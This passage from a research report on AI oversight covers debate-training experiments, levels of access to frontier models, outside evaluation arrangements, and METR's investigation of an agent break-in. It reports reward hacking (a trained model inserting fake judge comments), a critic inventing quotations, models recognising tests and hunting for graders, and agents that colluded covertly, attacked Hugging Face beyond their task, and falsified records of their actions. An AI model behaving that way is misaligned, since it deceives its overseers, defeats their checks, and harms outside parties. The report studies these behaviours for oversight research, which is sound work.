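| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, within chance |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. With gpt-oss, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16–31% under debate, where the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test whether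 both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no difference. This suggests that a single critique may be enough for a developer to label an answer, although the study didn't test training a model on those labels.

### Human judges with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Roughly half began with a false belief about the topic. In the main test, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also tried AI judges, including some with no planted beliefs.

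| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance. People who talked to a single consultant did slightly worse afterwards, falling from 51.3% to 48.8%.

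The gain among people is encouraging but smaller than it looks, because they started well below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than eight points above it. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised the final figure to 65.3%. The AI judges mostly started out right, so a debate had less room to improve their verdicts and more room to worsen them. These results and those from Elasky and colleagues make it risky to assume that a method that helps people will also help a cheap AI judge.

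### Training a stronger model through debate

These studies mostly measured whether debate improves a judge's verdicts. Debate was originally intended for training, where a model has thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this use at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

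They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob, the same model with a different prompt, wrote a critique. The judge then decided eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If *r* is the share of votes for Alice, the rewards were

$$\text{Alice: } r \qquad \text{Bob: } 1 - r$$

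If Alice won six of the eight votes, she would receive 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one model with the judge but no critic and another directly on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | As training went on |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
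| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held for many more steps |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

Kenton and colleagues call this the performance gap recovered, but the weak-to-strong experiments measure it differently, starting from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. The judge solved 66.7% of the new problems by itself. Measured from there, training with the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%.

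The stability matters more than the two extra points. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the peak. In the run without a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of the training, and in almost all of them after 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop these tricks in the debate runs, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

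The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its chain of thought and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique offset much of the effect. An extra round may therefore be useful in training, even though it did not improve the verdicts that Elasky and colleagues measured. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, and training for reward overrode the instruction. This was an easy test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a habit learned in training.

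Some of the stability may come from slower learning rather than from the critic. To keep the two-player training steady, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so Alice had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower learning wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak, but a run without a critic at the same learning rate would help separate the two effects. The evidence is also limited to eight runs: four with debate, three with the judge alone and one with correct answers.

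### One person questioning one model

Most people who use AI have no second system arguing against it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can safely accept a claim after questioning a single model. The setting resembles consultancy, where judges have often erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In their protocol, the model's explanations don't count as evidence. The person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

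Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. Someone can check the product of two large tables of numbers, for example, by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most *a*, and a true one passes with probability at least *b*, allowing for mistakes by the model and the person. After *n* checks,

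$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le a^n \qquad P(\text{accept a true claim}) \ge b^n$$

With *a* at 50% and *b* at 97%, the limits are as follows:

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | 3% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 54% |

More checks protect better against false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim. They also leave a tired reviewer with less effort for each check. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can succeed where one large check would fail, provided dividing the work makes each check easy enough.

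The method depends on finding checks that are likely to expose an error. If one entry in a ledger of 1,024 is wrong, a random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. An opponent who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it in ten rounds, and this is the main advantage of debate over questioning one model. For a research plan or a policy proposal, nobody knows how likely a given question is to expose a mistake, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used AI models in place of people, and whether the accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the models.

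### Do judges reward truth or persuasion?

A debater trained to win learns to say whatever convinces the judge. Defenders of debate reply that both sides can be persuasive and that the truth is easier to defend. Khan's experiment supports them for debates about a text the judge can't see, but the training study is less reassuring. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

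Training can still improve a model's answers when the critic is deceptive. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and arithmetic errors, yet Alice's mathematics improved. Kenton and colleagues describe a separate project in which accuracy rose even though the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. A critic that attacks every solution lowers all the scores, but right solutions can still score higher than wrong ones. The damage is greater if the critic's tricks work better against right answers, or if people rely on the critiques themselves.

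### Can two copies of a model catch each other's mistakes?

Alice and Bob are often the same model, so they may miss the same error or share the same false belief. The rewards encourage Bob to look for mistakes but don't teach him to recognise them. Debate can at best bring out what the debaters know or can work out. Its defenders can answer that the most worrying failures are those where a model knows something and doesn't tell its supervisor.

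A critic from another developer might have different blind spots, but simply adding one may not help. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than no critic at all. Variety among the judges may be easier to arrange. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed several models but fell slightly in panels of copies of one model.

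### Will the results carry over to questions without known answers?

Like the sandwiching tests, these experiments all used questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues came closer to real use by hiding the answers from the training process. But a mathematics problem still has one right answer, which a capable judge can sometimes work out alone. On matters of value or taste, an AI judge may have much more trouble telling a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering.

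Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could still help by breaking a vague judgement into smaller claims that the judge can check, such as whether an experiment's result has another explanation that was overlooked. They haven't tested this. As an intermediate step, they propose using tasks that graders can mark against detailed criteria to test whether a critic helps when an answer can be partly right.

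## What access to a frontier model consists of

For the debate-training experiment, researchers at Google DeepMind retrained one of the company's own models. An outside group that wanted to repeat the experiment on the same model would need Google's permission and a way to train the model, and a customer account provides neither.

Someone has independent research access, as defined earlier, only if they don't work for the developer, they choose what to study, and they can publish findings the developer dislikes. The definition doesn't require a minimum level of access to the model, so it can include someone who can only type questions into a chatbot and exclude a contractor with full use of the weights.

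### Six things that people call access

"Access" can mean use of the model, information about it, time, computing resources, freedom to choose the research question, or freedom to publish. A researcher can have some of these without the others.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a researcher who could use a model but lacked information about how it was trained. The researcher attributed the model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way. The explanation was wrong, though the observations were still valid.

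Reviewers can also receive information about a model without being able to use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes "holistic reviews", in which outsiders read a developer's documents and judge whether its safety conclusions follow from the evidence. They can find gaps in the reasoning, but they may miss that a safeguard described in the documents fails in practice.

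Computing resources matter even when anyone can buy access. A PhD student told Bucknall and Trager that running enough tests for statistically significant results got expensive. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs, so a small budget limits what a researcher can conclude. OpenAI had a subsidised access programme, but Bucknall and Trager doubted that it lowered the cost enough.

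Researchers' freedom to choose a question and publish usually depends on a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers mostly grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can use this arrangement to strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

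Researchers describe the depth of access with terms from software testing, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied to AI. Each level includes what the shallower ones allow, so each safety question has a minimum level of access realistically needed to answer it.

With **black-box access**, a researcher sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This is enough to test whether ordinary users can get a model to bypass its safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results come from the actual system rather than a description of it. But Casper and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A tester who gets a refusal also can't tell whether it came from the model or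 from a separate filter.

Black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include under black-box access earlier checkpoints, the raw chain of thought, a switch to turn off the safety filters, and a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

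**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher who can see these numbers can ask how likely a harmful answer is when it is too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose the answer is five tokens long and the model gives each one a probability of 0.1. The chance of the whole answer is

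$$0.1^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

If a model gives a particular harmful answer about once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who can only read outputs would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can also see the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a five-token answer by multiplying five numbers. The result covers only one wording, so the total chance of a harmful answer could be much higher.

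**White-box access** gives a researcher full use of a model's internals. They can read and change the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, and use the gradients, which show how small changes to the weights or the input would affect the result. This lets them check whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 suggested that a model can be aware of being graded without writing anything about it. A researcher could look for the activity that accompanies this awareness, suppress it and see whether the good behaviour continues. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes the general technique of erasing a concept from a model's internal representations and observing what changes. The reliability of the answer depends on how closely the activity matches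 the concept, since suppressing the wrong activity could change the behaviour for some other reason.

Researchers disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Fine-tuning, for example, can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the researcher's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the researcher can also change the loss function, which defines the quantity that training minimises. Readers therefore learn little from an evaluator's report of "grey-box access" unless it lists what the evaluator could do.

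Casper and colleagues treat information as a separate category, **outside-the-box access**, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Even someone with a full copy of the weights can't tell from them which data the developer excluded or which test results it left out of the system card.

### Structured access

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a researcher can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. In their comparison, this allows every testing technique that full white-box access does. If they are right, a developer could permit very deep study without handing over the model.

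This is a form of structured access, the controlled use of a model through an interface. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents structured access as a way out of a dilemma. If a developer publishes a model, it makes the model available for harmful uses, but if it withholds the model, outsiders can't learn enough to help make it safe.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) notes that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can keep the file and still let people use the tool, subject to two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. Both are much easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's servers, where the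 developer can monitor use, change the rules and withdraw access.

Shevlane contrasts this with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. Its makers published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. Users could find substitute code online, but without it the model couldn't generate anything, so withholding the code couldn't block bad uses while allowing good ones.

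For safety research, Shevlane suggests that an outsider could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals. The developer would run it and return the results. Approved researchers might get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone recreate the model. Shevlane leaves open how much analysis a developer could allow without revealing too much about the model.

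Under structured access, the developer can turn away a researcher whose findings it fears, unless someone else decides who gets access. Shevlane argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and require a minimum of access for outside researchers. He also argues that making models free to download doesn't necessarily spread power, because organisations that already have money, data and legal authority may benefit most.

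To study what access researchers would need, Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 used only models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. The sample ends in April 2023 and probably overstates the industry's share, because the search began with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. The interviews are more direct evidence that access shapes research. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said it was a significant factor in which projects they pursued.

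Bucknall and Trager distinguish five forms of access: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and obtaining supporting information and materials, such as training data or checkpoints. They recommend that developers build a "research API" with these features:

- clear information about which model a researcher is using and how the developer trained it
- the raw scores behind the token probabilities, and a choice of methods for picking tokens
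- fine-tuning
- continued access to older versions, so that others can repeat an experiment after a new release
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Sufficiently trusted researchers on relevant projects would get these features. Someone would still have to decide which researchers are trusted and which projects are relevant, so a well-designed interface doesn't guarantee that researchers can choose their own questions.

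### A common scale for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed way of describing what an evaluator received. Their subject is narrower than research in general: it is testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They separate model access, model information and the evaluation time frame. Model access runs from none before release through the black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. They grade information by type and by how much the developer discloses:

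| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, sensitive topics included, the model's intended behaviour | Share of data with both harmful and legitimate uses, and how much got past the filters | Detailed breakdown, how the developer selected and generated data, controlled searches |
| Deployment | The developer's standing instructions to the model, and its tools and permissions | Settings for the tools and for generating text | Design of the software that turns the model into an agent |
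| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Design, thresholds and error rates of the filters | Direct use of the filters, safety training data, rules on staff access |

Time frames for access range from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

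With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much during that time that the version the evaluators tested no longer resembles the one released.

More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities save time because evaluators need fewer runs to get a precise result. But extensive documents are of little use to a team with only a few days to read them, and some gaps can't be filled this way. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave can be very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the full training data.

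Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. They match these to the three standards that the EU code gives for "appropriate" access without spelling out what each requires in practice. Each level adds to the one before it:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Fine-tuning on own data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Full use of activations and gradients, a custom loss function, full access to the filters |
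| Information | Mostly minimal | Tool and text-generation settings, detailed test methods | Data breakdown, agent software, full internal reports, safety data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Major jumps where the release decision depends on the results |
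| Standard in the EU code | "best practice" | "the state of the art" | "more innovative" |

The match with the EU code is their interpretation. They acknowledge that the code is open to other readings and that they knew only about publicly reported arrangements. A developer that meets "best practice" or "the state of the art" doesn't necessarily comply with the code.

Practice often fell short of AL1. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet it, however deep their access was otherwise. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. The evidence for AL2 comes from features that companies had offered on separate occasions, such as OpenAI's fine-tuning in 2023. This suggests that each feature is feasible but doesn't show that any evaluator received them all together. Charnock and colleagues consider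 AL2 "clearly within reach". They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Other groups have adopted the scale, but not consistently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) used it in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts and added a category for computing infrastructure. They placed the raw chain of thought and the developer's standing instructions at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. An evaluator who reports AL1 access would therefore need to specify which version of the scale they mean.

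The scale also leaves out whether evaluators are free to choose their own questions and publish their findings. An evaluator could have AL3 access and still be unable to tell anyone what they found.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Outsiders study frontier models under several arrangements, and people often call all of them "third-party testing". Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. They use "assessment" to cover both. An audit is a systematic assessment meant to give others confidence that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard.

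The table shows how the main arrangements typically work. Contracts vary, and many are confidential.

| Kind of work | Who pays | Who picks the question | Who sees the evidence | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | A university, a funder or the researchers | The researchers | The researchers, as far as their access allows | The researchers |
| Commissioned testing | Usually the developer | The developer | The developer and the testers | The developer, unless the contract says otherwise |
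| Red-teaming under contract (attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses) | Usually the developer | The developer sets the area, the testers choose the attacks | The developer and the testers | Depends on the contract |
| Audit | Often the audited company | The auditor, guided by the company's claims or a standard | The auditor, including confidential records | The auditor or the company, often in summary |
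| Government testing | The government | The government, within its agreement with the developer | The government and the developer | The government, within secrecy rules and the agreement |

The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own tests. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff the developer lacks. Robustness assessments come closest to independent research because assessors choose their own methods. The developer still decides whom to invite and when. The Forum recommends sharing only "the minimum information necessary" and expects assessors to abide by confidentiality agreements.

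Payment can compromise a reviewer's judgement. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They recommend that AI auditors disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An unpaid evaluator can also depend on a developer. METR, for instance, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment but still needed Anthropic's permission.

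Governments can pay for their own tests, which removes the financial dependence. But they may still rely on a developer's cooperation, and Brundage and colleagues say most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. Officials also have their own priorities. In 2025 the US government directed its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to focus on national security, so an academic interested in how chatbots affect lonely teenagers might get little help there.

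### Borderline cases

An academic with a paid API account has independent research access if the developer's terms allow the study. They choose the question and can publish the answer, although they see only what other customers see. Five of the 18 academic papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample relied on an API. The developer can change its rules, block the account or withdraw the model. The account also doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally.

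A group that downloads an open-weight model has white-box access that nobody can take back. Some downloadable models may be close enough to the best to count as frontier models. But researchers told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that some behaviours appeared only in the largest closed models. For example, open models were worse at keeping track of what *x* and *y* stood for in a conversation. Open models have improved since, but researchers still can't use them to study something that only a closed model can do. The weights also don't reveal the training data or how the company makes decisions about safety.

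An evaluator bound to secrecy doesn't have independent research access, however much they can see. Evaluators can accept some limits on publishing and remain independent. They can leave out instructions for making a pathogen, or wait until the model's release, and still report that a safeguard failed. They lose their independence if the developer can veto that conclusion. Confidential work can still make a model safer. Brundage and colleagues report that UK and US government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. But if the findings stay secret, the public has to trust the developer's account of them.

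**A researcher employed by a rival developer** is harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and their staff have skills and computing power that few universities can match. They work outside the company they test, so they meet that part of the definition. But their employer may choose the question and control publication, and they have independent research access only if it leaves both decisions to them. The employer may also gain from making a competitor look bad or, if the testing is mutual, from going easy on a company that will soon test its own models. Readers should know who employs the researcher in any case. A stricter definition could exclude everyone in the industry, but company researchers wrote 37 of the 66 papers that Bucknall and Trager examined.

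## Why outside researchers' access matters for safety

Developers employ many safety researchers of their own, who can already study their company's models in depth. The argument for letting outsiders in as well has four premises:

1. Developers have reasons to miss faults in their models or to play them down.
2. Outsiders bring different methods, so they find faults that the developer's staff don't.
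3. Some faults don't show up in a model's outputs or in the version the company releases.
4. Developers act on what outsiders find.

If developers don't act on the findings, outside research may inform the public and still leave the models no safer.

### Developers testing their own models

A developer that finds a serious fault shortly before a launch has to delay the product or release it with the fault. Hurel and colleagues think the pace and commercial pressure of AI development can give even well-meaning companies blind spots. Yet companies do most of the published testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal.

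Companies also try to influence how closely outsiders can examine their AI systems. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

But companies also have incentives to allow outside scrutiny. A company can lose customers or be sued over a fault that surfaces after release, so it has good reason to find the fault first. Outside scrutiny also makes a company's assurances more believable, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says independent evaluations have a "critical role". These incentives are weaker when a model harms people who aren't customers, or when nobody can trace the harm back to the model.

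The argument for outside access applies even if developers are honest, because someone reading a system card can't tell whether the company searched hard and found nothing or barely searched. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can resolve this doubt by examining confidential material and publishing only the conclusion.

### How different the outsiders are

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, also takes skills that aren't needed to build models. Those skills do little to distinguish a company's product. An outside group can use the same experts at several companies if those companies give it access.

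Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the usual outside evaluators are independent enough. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, had asked companies in an open letter to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman replies that many of its members grew with funding from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and that people move between these groups and AI companies. The head of one evaluation group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds much of the evaluation work, and that some evaluators receive money from developers they assess.

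Outside evaluators' ties to developers weaken the claim that outsiders see what insiders miss. Evaluators with the same funders and similar careers probably agree on which risks deserve testing, so they may leave out the same ones. These ties don't make any particular finding wrong, and people who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems. But a wider range of outsiders would help more than giving more work to the same few groups.

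### What outputs can't reveal

Black-box testing cannot cover every input, and its results can also be misleading. According to Casper and colleagues, a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An evaluator who sees only outputs would record an improvement.

Deeper access also makes the search for failures more efficient. With gradients, an evaluator can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Researchers have also almost entirely undone the safety measures in some language models by fine-tuning the models on a small number of harmful examples, which showed that the dangerous abilities were still there.

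Casper and colleagues also consider how to test whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can collect conversations in which the chatbot treats conservatives and liberals alike, but the next conversation might be different. A white-box tester can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program fails, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander, because it may not be tracking the user's politics. It isn't proof, since the program may have missed a signal the chatbot uses.

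The best evidence of some faults is in the training data. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box tests because they work the same way on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, and carry less risk than deeper access. Their results also reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues agree that some black-box attacks on language models rival white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Tools for interpreting a model's internals are still unreliable. Evaluators with deep access therefore still need to run black-box tests.

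### Models that recognise a test

Black-box results reflect a model's real behaviour only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish testing from deployment and change its behaviour accordingly, for instance by acting more safely in tests.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the grading program during a test. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. The two rates come from different models, so they don't show how fast awareness is growing, but the interventions suggest that it affects behaviour.

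The effect on test results depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate *m* when it thinks a situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *e* of the tests. Then

$$\text{misbehaviour rate in tests} = (1 - e) \times m$$

If *e* is 20.6%, the tests show 79% of the true failure rate, a gap that would rarely change a decision, but if *e* is 95%, they show only a twentieth. Results with no failures also become less informative as *e* rises. Normally, 3,000 tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand. If the model recognised 90% of those tests, only 300 would count, and the limit would rise to one in a hundred.

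Evaluators rarely know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The chain of thought reveals some cases, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, as Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 suggested. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, which would let them examine a model's internals. The policy institute IAPS says in *Evaluation Awareness* that outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing, and it also asks policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose using game theory to design tests that allow for the possibility that a model understands its situation and acts strategically.

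### Faults that appear before release

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the most serious risks. A model could cause harm inside the company long before release, for example by starting a rogue deployment or trying to corrupt its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to warning signs, which nobody can learn about by testing the model. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, also makes late tests less reliable.

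Researchers studying training also need earlier versions of a model. Højmark and colleagues could not have studied how reward-seeking changed without the four checkpoints they had from one training run.

Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it was becoming an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced such a project at OpenAI in November. But Apollo's main example, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, supports the argument. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so outsiders would never have had a final version to test. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and testing it might have revealed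 some of the same tendencies.

### METR's investigation of the break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders can establish when a developer gives them access. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

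OpenAI supplied the data in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Draw only tentative conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | Estimate when events happened, and discover that most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Trace who wrote and read messages, and find that agents had altered some records |

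They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to find out how the test would score them so they could cheat. They believed the scoring program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

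The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search for agents that tried to warn people found none, though between three and six considered it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a falsified record of what the agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small experiments.

The investigators' most useful contribution may have been a check on their own evidence. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that those transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a much fuller set, in which METR traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. OpenAI had assembled the early set by searching for known signs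 of the intrusion, so the gaps don't imply that it was hiding anything. But conclusions based on that set would have been incomplete, and the problem came to light only because outsiders asked how the sample had been assembled.

The investigation left several things unchecked:

- **Scope.** OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. They also excluded how the behaviour had arisen.
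- **The main model.** OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, so METR couldn't question it or repeat the events.
- **The records.** METR saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but had to rely on the company's word. Just under a tenth of the activity on the message board was still missing.
- **The analysis.** The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the work. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. One overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets. METR couldn't rule out that some had misled it.

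OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR says the deletions didn't affect its conclusions, except in the places it marks. But it acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

The report is strong evidence of what the agents did during those days, but it can't show why training produced such agents or whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

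### Whether developers act on the findings

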